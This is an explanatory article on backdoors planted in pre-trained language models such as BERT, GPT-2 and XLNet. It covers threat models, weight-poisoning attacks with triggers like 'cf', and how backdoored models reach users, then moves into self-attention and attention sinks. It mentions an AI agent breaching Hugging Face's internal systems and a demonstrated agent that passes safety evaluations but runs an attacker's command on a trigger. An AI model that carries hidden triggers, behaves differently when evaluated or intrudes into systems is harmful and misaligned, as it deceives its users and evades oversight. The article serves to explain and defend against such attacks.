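# Backdoors in pre-trained language models: self-attention, fine-tuning and the attacks on BERT, GPT-2 and XLNet

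## What a backdoor in a downloaded language model is

A backdoor in a language model is a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger, which can be a word, a phrase or some other feature of the text. On all other input the model works as its user expects. Some researchers call this a trojan. Few teams that need a spam filter or a detector of toxic comments train the underlying network themselves. Most download one and adapt it with some thousands of labelled examples. Anyone who controlled the file before the download could have added a backdoor.

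The idea of backdooring a neural network goes back to BadNets, a 2017 attack on image classifiers, according to *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), which covers a US intelligence research programme. The tampered classifier did well on test images but mislabelled a stop sign with a simple visual mark on it. Versions for language models followed from 2020, most of them on BERT, GPT-2 and XLNet, three networks from 2018 and 2019 that are small by today's standards.

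### Pre-training and fine-tuning

A language model takes in text as tokens, each a word or a piece of a word. BERT, for instance, splits the rare string "uw" into "u" and "w". The model looks up an embedding for each token, which is a vector, or list of numbers, that represents the token. The embeddings then pass through a stack of layers, and each layer recomputes every token's vector using the vectors around it. The model's weights are the numbers that determine this computation, and they include the embeddings. The version of BERT used in most of the experiments has 12 layers, 768 numbers in each vector and 110 million weights.

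Training means adjusting the weights. The training loss is a number that measures how wrong the model's outputs are on a set of examples. For a classifier it is usually the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct label, so a model that gave the correct label 99.9% has a loss of about 0.001, and one that gave it 0.1% has a loss of about 6.9. The gradient tells, for each weight, in which direction and how steeply the loss would change if that weight moved a little. In its simplest form a training step moves every weight slightly against the gradient:

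$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta \nabla L(\theta)$$

Here $\theta$ stands for all the weights, $L$ for the loss and $\eta$ for the learning rate, which sets the size of the step. Under this rule, a weight whose gradient is zero does not change.

Language models go through two stages of training. In pre-training, the network learns from a huge amount of unlabelled text, for example by predicting blanked-out words. In fine-tuning, a user takes the finished weights, puts a small classifier (the task layer) on top, and trains the combination on labelled data for one downstream task, such as telling positive from negative reviews. Pre-training is so expensive that most practitioners download the weights from a public source. *Weight Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Models* (Kurita, Michel and Neubig, 2020) points this out and examines whether the practice is safe.

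### A film-review classifier and the token "cf"

Kurita and colleagues tampered with BERT's weights and then fine-tuned the model, as any user would, on short sentences from film reviews. The resulting classifier gave a test sentence that calls a film "lifeless" a 0.10% probability of being positive, which is about right. When they inserted the token "cf" before "lifeless", the probability rose to 100%, although a human reader would see the same hostile review with a typing error.

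Kurita and colleagues chose "cf" and four other short strings as triggers because they are rare in a large collection of books. A common word such as "the" would appear in ordinary reviews and flip them too, and somebody would notice. The researchers also expected fine-tuning to overwrite a backdoor tied to a common word.

It is mechanically ordinary for a model to change its behaviour when its input contains a certain string. *Can we find whether models have been backdoored*, by Hughes, Xing and colleagues, gives the example of a prompt that opens with "Respond Spanish:", which makes a language model answer in Spanish. In a sense this is also a backdoor, and every large model has an enormous number of them. The "cf" trigger is different because somebody put the behaviour there for their own ends and the user does not know about it. Neither fact is visible in the weights, which makes it harder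 than it first seems to devise a test for backdoors.

### The threat model

In security research, a threat model describes who the attacker is, what they can access and what they know. An attack through a downloaded language model happens in the following order.

1. The attacker takes an honest pre-trained model, changes its weights and publishes the result. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Trojaning Language Models for Fun and Profit*, assume that the attacker leaves the architecture alone, since a user could spot a change there by checking the model's specification.
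2. The user downloads the model, adds a task layer and fine-tunes on clean data. The attacker has no hand in this. The user checks the accuracy, finds it normal and puts the system into service.
3. The attacker sends the system a text that contains the trigger.

*Backdoor Pre-trained Models Can Transfer to All* (Shen, Ji and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a company that fine-tunes the downloaded model into a spam filter. The attacker gets spam e-mails past the filter by adding the trigger to them. When the model is used to write text, the user, rather than the attacker, types the prompts, so Zhang and colleagues had to allow for triggers that appear in natural sentences the attacker never sees.

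Kurita and colleagues put the attacker's aim into symbols. Let $FT(\theta)$ be the weights that come out when the user fine-tunes from $\theta$. Let $L_P$ be a loss that is low when the classifier assigns triggered texts to the attacker's chosen class, and $L_{FT}$ the ordinary loss on the user's task. The attacker looks for tampered weights $\theta_P$ that make

$$L_P(FT(\theta_P))$$

as small as possible, while keeping $L_{FT}(FT(\theta_P)) \approx L_{FT}(FT(\theta))$, so that the user sees the same performance as with honest weights. All the difficulty sits in $FT$. BadNets-style attacks on a finished model only have to make the backdoor work in the weights that the attacker hands over. Here the user will go on to change those weights, with settings that the attacker never learns.

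Zhang and colleagues limit their threat model to files from sources that the user cannot verify and has no reason to trust. Someone who downloads BERT from Google and confirms that the file arrived intact falls outside it, unless the tampering happened at Google.

The attacker's assumed knowledge of the task varies widely between papers and affects the results. Kurita and colleagues tested two cases. In the first, the attacker has the user's full fine-tuning dataset, which can happen because many people fine-tune on public data. In the second, the attacker has only a similar dataset, such as Amazon product reviews when the user will train on film reviews. The attacker doesn't know the learning rate or the optimiser in either case. Zhang and colleagues assumed that the attacker has either a small share of the task data, such as 2.5%, or similar data, and doesn't know the task layer.

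Shen and colleagues dropped the requirement. Their attacker does not know whether the model will sort spam, reviews or news. The trigger makes the pre-trained model pass a fixed vector, its output representation, to the task layer, and the attacker can learn which label that vector produces only by probing the finished system. Such a backdoor is task-agnostic, while one built for a known or guessed task is task-specific. Shen and colleagues call it impractical to assume that the attacker knows the task. That seems too harsh for the similar-data case, because an attacker who uploads a model as a sentiment classifier can guess quite well how people will use it.

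### Attack success rate and clean accuracy

Two numbers describe how well a backdoor works. Attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs on which the model does what the attacker wants. For the film-review classifier one takes the negative reviews in the test set, inserts "cf" into each, and counts:

$$\text{attack success rate} = \frac{\text{triggered negative reviews classified as positive}}{\text{all triggered negative reviews}}$$

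Kurita and colleagues call the same quantity the label flip rate. It is measured over many texts, unlike the jump from 0.10% to 100% in the classifier's confidence about one sentence. Clean accuracy is the model's accuracy on inputs without a trigger.

A high success rate means little unless the model also performs well on clean inputs. A broken classifier that answers "positive" to everything scores 100%. Kurita and colleagues met a milder version of this problem on spam detection. A plain attack, which trained the model on triggered examples without accounting for later fine-tuning, let 97.1% of triggered spam through, but the score on clean mail fell from 99.0 to 41.0, too low for anyone to deploy the filter. (The score is macro F1, which averages over the two classes a measure that penalises both missed and false detections.) A more careful variant kept the clean score at 98.8, but its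 success rate was 0.4%, no better than with an untampered model. On film reviews, the careful variant had a success rate of 100% and a clean accuracy of 93.1%, compared with 4.2% and 92.9% for the untampered model. The baseline success rate is 4.2% rather than zero because even an untampered model gets some negative reviews wrong.

Hughes and colleagues make the same point from the defender's side, arguing that a backdoor that spoils the model is not worth defending against because the model would fail an ordinary audit. They also show that a single clean benchmark can miss damage. In their tests on newer, larger models, backdoors left accuracy on three common benchmarks mostly unchanged, but changed scores on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats popular falsehoods, by −7.5 to +10 points.

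Shen and colleagues point out that attack success rate depends on how many times the tester inserts the trigger and on how long the text is. Kurita and colleagues inserted one trigger into film-review sentences of about 11 words and 30 triggers into e-mail chains of about 328 words, so their percentages for the two tasks aren't directly comparable. Shen and colleagues prefer to report the smallest number of insertions that changes the label. Most other papers still report the percentage, so comparing two of them means checking the insertion count first.

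### Attacks that look similar

An adversarial example also makes a model fail on a strange input, but the attacker finds that input by searching and leaves the weights unchanged. Some searches find short strings that work on many different texts, much like triggers. Kurita and colleagues describe their own attack as the reverse, since they fix the trigger and change the weights until it works. A backdoor attacker can therefore choose almost any trigger in advance, while an attacker using adversarial examples is limited to inputs the search finds. The user can remove a backdoor by going back to untampered weights, but this doesn't stop adversarial examples, which work on those weights too.

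In data poisoning, an attacker slips doctored examples into a training set, and the developer's own training then puts the backdoor into the model. Reese and colleagues list this separately from tampering with the weights directly and from a rarer kind of backdoor that hides in the network's architecture. Poisoning can happen as early as pre-training. Anthropic notes that anyone can publish web pages that may end up in the pre-training text of a large model. Someone who downloads the model may get the same bad file whether the attacker poisoned the data or altered the weights. But when the attacker has altered a published model, the user's own fine-tuning data are clean, so inspecting them won't reveal the backdoor.

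Malicious code in a model file is a much more ordinary danger than a backdoor in the weights. Many model files use pickle, a Python storage format that can run code when a program loads the file. That code can harm the computer whether or not the file contains a working network. Safetensors, a newer format, prevents this, but the survey *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026) observes that it does nothing about harmful behaviour in the model itself. A weight backdoor needs no malicious code because it consists of changes to the numbers that the file is meant to store.

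Malicious chat templates are a borderline case. A file in GGUF, a popular format for running models on one's own computer, contains a template that arranges the conversation before it reaches the network. Pillar Security (2025) showed that instructions hidden in this template can change the model's answers only when certain prompts arrive. Someone who sees only the answers would find this hard to tell from a backdoor in the weights, but the weights have not been tampered with, and a person can open the template and read it.

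### How tampered weights could reach a user

The simplest way to distribute a backdoored model is to upload it to a model repository. Hugging Face, the largest, lets anyone publish. Kurita and colleagues suggest that an attacker could pose as a mirror of a well-known set of weights or offer a version for a specialized field. The second approach is more plausible because nobody expects a biomedical BERT to match the original weights, and many such models come from people whose identity the user cannot check.

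"Abliterated" models, a newer class of variants, fit this description even better. They are copies from which somebody has removed the tendency to refuse requests. In *Ghost Hunt*, Harabor, Ye and colleagues count over 9,000 models on Hugging Face with that word in their names, most of them from individual uploaders and some with millions of downloads. Each differs from its original on purpose, so a difference in the weights doesn't by itself prove that a model has a backdoor.

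A backdoor can also arrive in an update. Zhang and colleagues argue that users who have already built a system around a model will be tempted to install a new version without inspecting it much. Adapters, small files of extra weights that modify a model without replacing it, are shared even more loosely. According to *Model-as-a-Trojan* (2026), which draws on earlier research, backdoored adapters can spread as people merge them and upload the results.

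An attacker could also break in and alter a model that people already trust. Help Net Security's *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* (2026) lists a compromised account, development pipeline or storage system as possible ways in, which put a company's own models at risk as well as downloaded ones. Reese and colleagues describe how researchers at the security company Wiz got into public and private models on Hugging Face through weak isolation between customers. In July 2026 an autonomous AI agent broke into Hugging Face's internal systems, though the company said it had seen no evidence of tampering with public models, according to Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026).

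### Demonstrations and real incidents

Researchers have shown several times that a backdoored model can be uploaded to a public repository. Shen and colleagues uploaded theirs to Hugging Face, labelled as backdoored to prevent harm, and reported it to the company. They write that Hugging Face confirmed "a serious threat". The confirmation concerns what the platform would accept and is not evidence that anyone had attacked a user this way. Reese and colleagues mention PoisonGPT, a tampered model that researchers offered under a name close to a legitimate one.

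Demonstrating a backdoor in a current model has become cheap. In July 2026, the security lecturer Katie Paxton-Fear got an open-weight model to reliably produce vulnerable code in about an hour for under $100, according to Digital Trends' *This experiment shows how easy it is to poison an open-weight AI*. In November, Microsoft's researchers presented an agent that behaved normally in standard safety evaluations but ran an attacker's command when a trigger appeared. The trigger could be as simple as a change of date. Help Net Security reports that Microsoft had not seen attackers use the technique.

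Real attackers have been busy on the same platforms, with different tools:

- In March 2026 a supposed copy of the Qwen2 language model drew 108 downloads in three days. Ali, in *Reverse Shell Malware Disguised as Qwen2 Model on Hugging Face*, found no model weights in it, only code that gave the attacker remote control of the computer.
- In May a look-alike of an OpenAI privacy tool reached the top of Hugging Face's trending list. HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository* (2026) traces the harm to a loader script that fetched password-stealing software. The page showed about 244,000 downloads, a figure that The Hacker News' *Fake OpenAI Privacy Filter Repo Hits #1 on Hugging Face* (2026) treats as probably inflated.
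- The same month, Ali's *Malicious ML Model Report* (2026) described shared adapter files that searched the computer for sensitive data as soon as a program loaded them.

The incident closest to a true backdoor came in late November 2026. 黃's *免費本地AI藏致命木馬*, published by the Hong Kong outlet HK01, reports that the security group Malspark scanned more than 3.27 million Hugging Face repositories and found five malicious ones. The attackers behind one group of models first offered clean files, waited for downloads to accumulate, and then made the files malicious through an update on 26 November. Three other models, aimed at AI agents that can operate a computer, responded to particular words in the conversation by telling the agent to fetch and run a script. Those words were in practice a trigger, but the mechanism was in the chat template rather than the weights. The five repositories had 2,807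 downloads before Hugging Face took them down.

As of early December 2026, there appears to be no publicly confirmed case of a real attacker planting a backdoor in a language model's weights. Reese and colleagues reached the same view in January, writing that "hidden triggers are not currently being seen in the wild". They based this partly on their programme's own detectors, which had found no coordinated attack in models from public repositories.

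Weight backdoors could exist without anyone having found them. Malicious code can be detected when it contacts a server or opens a file, and repositories scan for it. A good weight backdoor does nothing until it receives its trigger, and the victim may then see only one misfiled e-mail. It is also quite possible that few exist, because attackers have easier methods. A thief who wants passwords can already get them with a loader script, while a backdoored spam filter is useful only if somebody downloads that model, deploys it and lets the attacker send it messages.

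## How self-attention weighs the relations between words

In the film-review classifier, the token "cf" reversed the classification of a whole sentence. To do that, it had to change the vector that the task layer classifies, which belongs to a different position in the text. Self-attention is the only part of a transformer that carries information from one position to another. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the transformer for machine translation, and BERT, GPT-2 and XLNet all build on its attention mechanism.

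### One attention head, step by step

Each layer of a transformer contains several attention heads that work side by side. A head takes in one vector per token. In the first layer these vectors are the embeddings, and in later layers they are the outputs of the layer below. Write $x_i$ for the vector of token $i$. The head multiplies it by three matrices of learned weights, $W^Q$, $W^K$ and $W^V$, and gets three new vectors:

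$$q_i = x_i W^Q, \qquad k_i = x_i W^K, \qquad v_i = x_i W^V$$

Each token has a query, a key and a value. The names come from databases, where a query picks out records by their keys and returns the values stored there. In attention, every key matches the query to some degree, rather than either matching or not, so the head returns a blend of all the values.

To find out how much token $i$ should draw from token $j$, the head takes the dot product of $q_i$ and $k_j$, which means multiplying their matching entries and adding up the results. It divides this by $\sqrt{d_k}$, where $d_k$ is the number of entries in a key, and the result is the score. The softmax function then turns the scores into weights:

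$$\alpha_{ij} = \frac{e^{\,q_i \cdot k_j/\sqrt{d_k}}}{\sum_{l} e^{\,q_i \cdot k_l/\sqrt{d_k}}}$$

The denominator sums over all the tokens, so the weights for token $i$ are positive and add up to one. The head's output for token $i$ is the weighted sum of the values, $\sum_j \alpha_{ij} v_j$. Researchers say that token $i$ "attends to" token $j$ when $\alpha_{ij}$ is large.

Vaswani and colleagues write the whole computation, for all tokens at once, in one line:

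$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V) = \text{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^T}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V$$

$Q$, $K$ and $V$ are matrices that hold the queries, keys and values, one row per token. $K^T$ is $K$ with its rows and columns swapped, so for a text of $n$ tokens $QK^T$ is an $n \times n$ table that contains the dot product of every query with every key. The softmax works on each row of the table separately.

Dividing by $\sqrt{d_k}$ keeps the scores moderate. If the entries of a query and a key are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1, their dot product has variance $d_k$. With 64 entries, a typical dot product has a magnitude of about 8. The softmax exponentiates the scores, and $e^8$ is roughly 3,000, so without the division one token would often take nearly all the weight even before training. Vaswani and colleagues suspected that the softmax has extremely small gradients in this range, which would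 slow training.

### A worked example

Take the text "a dull film" and follow one head as it computes the output for "film". The numbers are purely illustrative. Let the embeddings of the three tokens be $(1,0)$, $(0,2)$ and $(1,1)$, and let the head's weights be

$$W^Q=\begin{pmatrix}0&1\\1&1\end{pmatrix},\quad W^K=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix},\quad W^V=\begin{pmatrix}2&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}$$

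Multiplying $(1,1)$ by $W^Q$ gives "film" the query $(1,2)$. To keep the arithmetic short, this example uses a $W^K$ that leaves the embeddings unchanged. Since $d_k = 2$, each dot product is divided by $\sqrt{2} \approx 1.41$.

| Token | Key | Value | Dot product with (1,2) | Score | e to the score | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | (1,0) | (2,0) | 1 | 0.71 | 2.03 | 0.07 |
| dull | (0,2) | (0,2) | 4 | 2.83 | 16.92 | 0.62 |
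| film | (1,1) | (2,1) | 3 | 2.12 | 8.34 | 0.31 |

The exponentials add up to 27.29, and dividing each by this total gives the weights. The output for "film" is

$$0.07\,(2,0) + 0.62\,(0,2) + 0.31\,(2,1) \approx (0.76,\ 1.55)$$

"Dull" contributes 1.24 of the 1.55 in the second entry. The vector at the position of "film" now contains information about what kind of film it is, and the next layer can use it. Without the division by $\sqrt{2}$, "dull" would have had a weight of 0.71 instead of 0.62.

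### The rest of the layer

One head gives each token only one set of weights, so it can't easily follow grammar and word order at the same time. A layer therefore runs several heads, each with its own three matrices, joins their outputs end to end and multiplies the result by a further matrix, $W^O$:

$$\text{MultiHead}(Q,K,V) = \text{Concat}(\text{head}_1, \dots, \text{head}_h)\,W^O$$

The version of BERT with 768 numbers per vector has 12 attention heads in each of its 12 layers, or 144 in all. Each head works with vectors of 64 numbers.

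The layer then adds this result to the vector that came in. Because of this shortcut, called a residual connection, a head whose output is close to zero barely changes the token's vector. Layer normalisation rescales the vectors to keep their size under control. Vaswani and colleagues applied it after the addition, while most large models now apply it before the attention step, according to *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (Gu, Pang and colleagues, 2024).

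After attention comes a feed-forward network, which processes each position separately:

$$\text{FFN}(x) = \max(0,\ xW_1 + b_1)\,W_2 + b_2$$

Here $W_1$ and $W_2$ are weight matrices, $b_1$ and $b_2$ are learned vectors, and the maximum replaces negative entries with zero. In the original transformer, this step expanded each vector from 512 numbers to 2,048 and then reduced it back to 512. The step can transform the information that attention has brought to a position, but it can't bring in more from elsewhere in the text.

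The attention formula does not depend on word order. Shuffling the tokens would not change the output for any of them, so transformers need separate information about position. Vaswani and colleagues added to each embedding a vector built from sine and cosine waves of different wavelengths, and found that learned position vectors worked almost equally well. BERT and GPT-2 use learned vectors. Many newer models instead rotate the queries and keys by an angle that depends on position, so that the score reflects how far apart two tokens are.

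### Attention in both directions and causal attention

In BERT, every token can attend to every other, before or after it. GPT-2 uses causal attention, in which a token attends only to itself and to earlier tokens. A mask enforces this by setting the scores of all later tokens to minus infinity before the softmax, which makes their weights zero.

In the worked example, the query for "dull" is $(2,2)$, and with attention in both directions its weights are 0.11 for "a", 0.45 for itself and 0.45 for "film". A causal mask removes "film" and raises the other two weights to 0.20 and 0.80. The first token, "a", can then attend only to itself, with a weight of 1, whatever its query and key are.

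This affects where a trigger can act. In BERT, a trigger can directly influence the vector at every position, while in GPT-2 it can influence only the vectors at its own position and later ones. A trigger anywhere in the text can still affect GPT-2's predictions. As Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues (2024) point out in *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)*, the predictions of a GPT-style model depend on the vector of the final token, which attends to the whole text. XLNet, which learns to predict tokens in a shuffled order, falls between the two.

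### How one token can dominate

Suppose that, for some query, one token has a score of $s$ and $n$ other tokens all have a score of 0. Since $e^0 = 1$, the softmax gives the first token a weight of

$$\frac{e^s}{e^s + n}$$

| Score s | Weight among 20 others | Weight among 300 others |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.05 | 0.003 |
| 1 | 0.12 | 0.01 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.06 |
| 5 | 0.88 | 0.33 |
| 7 | 0.98 | 0.79 |

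Each extra point of score multiplies a token's weight relative to any other token by about 2.7. In a short text, a lead of 5 points gives the token most of the weight. In a text of 300 tokens, the same lead gives it only a third, and it would need a score of about 7.7 to get back to 0.88. Repeating the token also raises its combined weight. Thirty copies, each 5 points ahead of 300 other tokens, would together hold 94% of the weight. This may partly explain why Kurita and colleagues inserted 30 triggers into long e-mails but only one into short review sentences.

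The calculation is idealised. Real scores vary from token to token, each token has its own query and therefore its own set of weights, and the model combines many heads over many layers. A lead of 5 is at least plausible. Veličković and colleagues fed about 4,000 tokens of program code to two Gemma models, small open models from Google, and measured the gap between the highest and lowest score in each head. The gap averaged 5.7 in the smaller model and 5.8 in the larger, and ranged from 0.09 to 32.7 in individual heads.

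They also proved that dilution is unavoidable in any transformer with a fixed vocabulary and ordinary softmax attention. In such a model, the gap between the highest and lowest score never exceeds some limit $\delta$, so each of the $n$ tokens in a text has a weight between $e^{-\delta}/n$ and $e^{\delta}/n$. All the weights therefore shrink towards zero as the text grows. If $\delta$ is 5.7, no token in a text of 4,000 tokens can receive more than about 7% of the weight. In an experiment, they trained a head to find the largest item in sets of up to 16. The head picked the item out cleanly at that size, but its attention spread out as they kept doubling the set.

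*SSA* (2025) emphasises the opposite problem, that attention collapses onto a single token once the gap in scores is large enough, whether or not the token is relevant to the task. The two findings are compatible because the formula includes both the score gap and the number of competing tokens. A trigger's attention weight in one-line reviews is therefore weak evidence of its weight in long documents.

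*A Study of the Attention Abnormality in Trojaned BERTs* (Lyu, Zheng and colleagues, 2022) found that a trigger word in a backdoored BERT model often pulls a head's attention towards itself. *Uncovering and Aligning Anomalous Attention Heads to Defend Against NLP Backdoor Attacks* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports that sentence-length triggers spread attention more widely.

### A high weight needs a value vector that matters

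The output of a head is a sum of value vectors multiplied by their weights, so a token with a high weight and a very short value vector contributes almost nothing. In an example from *Attention Approximates Sparse Distributed Memory* (2021), a weight of 0.1 on a value vector of length 20 contributes 2.0, twice as much as a weight of 1.0 on a vector of length 1. In GPT-2, tokens with low weights can have very long value vectors.

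Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, measured how much a token contributes by multiplying its attention weight by the length of its value vector after it had passed through $W^O$. On 992 passages from Wikipedia, the lengths in BERT typically varied by about 22% around a head's average. Rarer words tended to have longer vectors, with a rank correlation of 0.75 between rarity and length, while rarity had almost no correlation (0.06) with the attention weight. BERT apparently reduces the contribution of common words by giving them shorter vectors rather than by attending to them less. A rare trigger such as "cf" might therefore have a fairly long value vector even before anyone tampers with the model, though Kobayashi and colleagues did not study triggers.

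The vector's length matters, but it must also point in a direction that later layers and the task layer respond to. An attacker who controls the weights can change the embedding, the matrices that produce the scores, and the matrices that determine what a token contributes.

A token with a high attention weight and a negligible value vector still reduces the contributions of the other tokens. If it takes 88% of the weight, those contributions shrink to 12% of what they would otherwise be. The head then adds very little to the token being updated, and the residual connection carries that token's old vector forward almost unchanged. Attention heads in ordinary models do this very often.

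### What heads do in ordinary models

In *What Does BERT Look At?*, Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues (2019) ran BERT on 1,000 passages from Wikipedia and recorded the attention weights in all 144 heads. Some heads follow word order. Four put more than half of their attention on the previous token, and five on the next. Others, mostly in the lower layers, spread their attention so widely that no word gets more than about 10%.

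A few heads track grammar closely. To test this, the researchers took the word with the highest weight as the head's prediction and compared it with linguists' annotations. Their baseline was the best fixed rule, such as always choosing the next word.

| Relation | Best head | Fixed rule |
|---|---|---|
| Determiner and its noun ("the" and "dog") | 94.3% | 51.7% |
| Direct object and its verb | 86.8% | 40.0% |
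| Possessive and its noun | 80.5% | 47.7% |
| Noun modifying another noun | 70.4% | 70.2% |
| All relations together | 34.5% | 26.3% |

The last two rows show that the results in the first three do not hold for every relation. No single head tracks grammar in general, and on some relations the best head does no better than always picking the word a fixed distance away. Another head links expressions that refer to the same person or thing. It found a correct earlier mention 65% of the time, compared with 69% for a hand-written system of rules. BERT learned all this from unlabelled text.

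However, much of BERT's attention goes to tokens with no meaning of their own. BERT adds a classification token at the start of each input and a separator after each passage. In layers 6 to 10, more than half of all attention went to the separators. If attention were spread evenly, each of the two separators in a 128-token input would get less than 1%. Lyu and colleagues found the same imbalance when they ran backdoored sentiment classifiers built on BERT on clean film reviews. They counted the heads in which most tokens gave their highest weight to the same token. On average, about 7 heads focused on a strongly positive or negative word, 10 on some other word, and 47 on the classification token, a separator, a comma or a full stop.

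Clark and colleagues proposed that attention to the separator is a "no-op", a way for a head to do nothing when its function doesn't apply. In the head that links objects to verbs, for example, words that aren't nouns mostly attend to the separator. From layer 5 upwards, slightly changing the attention to separators also had hardly any effect on BERT's predictions. The researchers found evidence against another explanation, that separators collect information about the whole passage for other heads to read. Tokens that gather information should attend broadly, but the separators gave more than 90% of their attention to themselves and each other.

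Kobayashi and colleagues then explained how a head can do nothing while giving a token so much weight. The separator's value vectors are short, and they tend to be shortest where its weights are highest (a rank correlation of −0.69), so the weight and the vector's length largely cancel. They reported a similar result for the classification token, but *Effective Attention Sheds Light On Interpretability* (2021) disputes this. It found that removing the portion of the attention weights that has no effect on the output lowered the weight of separators and punctuation but not of the classification token.

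### Attention sinks

An attention sink is a token that draws a great deal of attention but carries little meaning. The name comes from work on large models that generate text. According to *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026), engineers tried to save memory by having a model keep only the most recent tokens. Its predictions became much worse once it dropped the first few tokens of the text, but keeping four of them restored its performance. The survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) covers more than 200 studies of attention sinks in many kinds of language models and in image models.

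In GPT-2 the sink is the first position. Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel (2026), in *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2*, studied the smallest version on 300 texts of 40 tokens each. In layers 4 to 11, tokens in the second half of a text gave the first position 56% of their attention on average. Erasing the first token's own embedding made almost no difference. Replacing its position vector with that of the second position reduced the figure to 1.7%, so the sink depends on the position, not the word. The researchers traced the sink to a constant that GPT-2 adds to every query. The first position's key aligns with this constant, which raises its score for every token in the text.

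In GPT-2, the first token therefore reduces the attention weight that a trigger can get. Suppose that the first token holds 56% of the weight and 20 other tokens share the rest equally. A new token that scores 5 points above those 20 would get 77% of the weight, instead of the 88% it would get without the first token.

The most widely discussed explanation is that the weights must add up to one, so a head has to put its attention somewhere even when it has nothing useful to add. Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, describe a clear example in the larger Gemma model. If the previous token is an apostrophe, the head attends to it sharply, and otherwise it attends to the first token of the text. The apostrophe has the longest value vector and the first token the shortest, so the head changes a token's vector substantially when it attends to the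 apostrophe and barely at all when it attends to the first token.

This head has the basic form of a trigger, although nobody tampered with the model. In *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers*, Ran-Milo (2026) analysed such behaviour mathematically, using a task in which a model must output the average of the preceding tokens when a certain cue appears and zero everywhere else. He proved that any single-layer softmax model that comes close enough to solving the task must put nearly all its attention on the first token wherever the cue is absent. The model can't avoid this by giving the ordinary tokens empty value vectors, because it needs their contents for the average. For models with several layers, the proof guarantees such a sink only in at least one layer and at some position. A variant of attention whose weights need not add up to one can solve the task without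 a sink. A head that stays inactive until it meets one particular token is therefore normal, which is awkward for anyone looking for backdoors.

Barbero and colleagues think sinks also keep deep models from mixing tokens together too much. When they changed one word in a prompt, for example "greatest" to "best", the change spread much further through Gemma if they had removed the special token at the start. Their account predicts more sinks in larger models, and the Llama 3.1 family fits this prediction. In the smallest version, 46% of heads gave the first token at least 80% of their attention, compared with 78% in the largest.

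The causal mask also contributes to attention sinks. It lets the first token attend only to itself, so that token's value never mixes with any others. In *It's Not RoPE that Creates Sinks*, Kiya, Ohashi and colleagues (2026) forced the sixteenth token to attend only to itself too, and it became a sink in all five models they tested. The share of heads that treated it as a sink rose from under 1% to 84% in one Llama model, but reached only 15% in a Mistral model. The mask can't be the only cause, since BERT has no causal mask and still concentrates attention on separators.

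*The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) concludes that sinks are not necessary, because changes to a model's design can suppress them without making it worse at predicting text. This is consistent with Ran-Milo's proof, which covers only plain softmax attention, because designers can give a head another way to do nothing. In *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025) multiplied a head's output by numbers between 0 and 1, using a gate that BERT, GPT-2 and XLNet lack. The first token's average share of attention fell from 46.7% to 4.8%, and the model performed slightly better. *Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes* (2026) attributes this to the gate weakening both what the sink adds to the output and, during training, the gradients that pass through the sink.

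Sinks form during pre-training. In a small model that Gu and colleagues trained from scratch, they appeared between 1,000 and 2,000 training steps and then grew stronger. Later chatbot training changed them little. In the 8-billion-weight Llama 3, the first token was a sink in 99% of heads both before and after chatbot training, and in a Mistral model the share fell from 97% to 88%.

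## How BERT, GPT-2 and XLNet are pre-trained and fine-tuned

BERT, GPT-2 and XLNet have very similar layers and differ mainly in what they predict during pre-training. The prediction task determines which tokens a model can attend to, and therefore which of its output vectors are useful to a classifier.

### BERT: hidden words and sentence pairs

Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) trained BERT on two tasks at once. The first is to recover hidden words. If the training program hides the last word of "my dog is hairy", BERT has to predict "hairy" from the other three.

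BERT's pre-training program picks 15% of the tokens at random. It replaces 80% of these with a mask token and 10% with a random token, and leaves the other 10% unchanged. BERT must predict the original token in all three cases. Devlin and colleagues chose this mixture because the mask token never appears in a user's data, and they did not want the model to depend on it. The mixture made almost no difference after ordinary fine-tuning. On MNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, accuracy was 84.2% with the mixture and 84.3% when the program always used the mask token.

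Let $x$ be the original text, $\hat{x}$ the altered one and $M$ the set of chosen positions. The loss for this task is

$$L_{\text{BERT}} = -\sum_{i \in M} \log p(x_i \mid \hat{x})$$

To get the probabilities, the model computes the dot product of its final vector at position $i$ with the embedding of each of the roughly 30,000 tokens in its vocabulary, then applies a softmax. Pre-training therefore uses the embeddings both to represent tokens at the input and to score candidate tokens at the output.

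The second task is to judge whether one passage follows another. "He bought a gallon of milk" is a plausible next sentence after "the man went to the store", while "penguins are flightless birds" is not. In half of the training pairs, the second passage really does follow the first. BERT judges this from the final vector of the classification token and is right 97% to 98% of the time.

The benefit of the second task is doubtful. When Devlin and colleagues left it out, accuracy fell by 3.5 points on a test of matching questions to answers, but by only 0.1 points on SST-2, the collection of film-review sentences that Kurita and colleagues used for their classifier. XLNet's developers later found no consistent benefit and dropped the task.

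Most of the backdoor experiments use BERT-base, which has 12 layers and 110 million weights. About 23 million of these, or a fifth, are token embeddings. BERT-large has 24 layers with 16 heads each and 340 million weights. Both were pre-trained on books and the English Wikipedia, about 3.3 billion words in all. Pre-training each model took four days, on 16 of Google's specialised chips for BERT-base and 64 for BERT-large.

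### GPT-2: the next token

GPT-2 reads "my dog is" and has to predict the next token, which might be "hairy". Radford, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, trained it at OpenAI on this task alone. The loss adds up the errors at every position:

$$L_{\text{GPT-2}} = -\sum_{i} \log p(x_i \mid x_1, \dots, x_{i-1})$$

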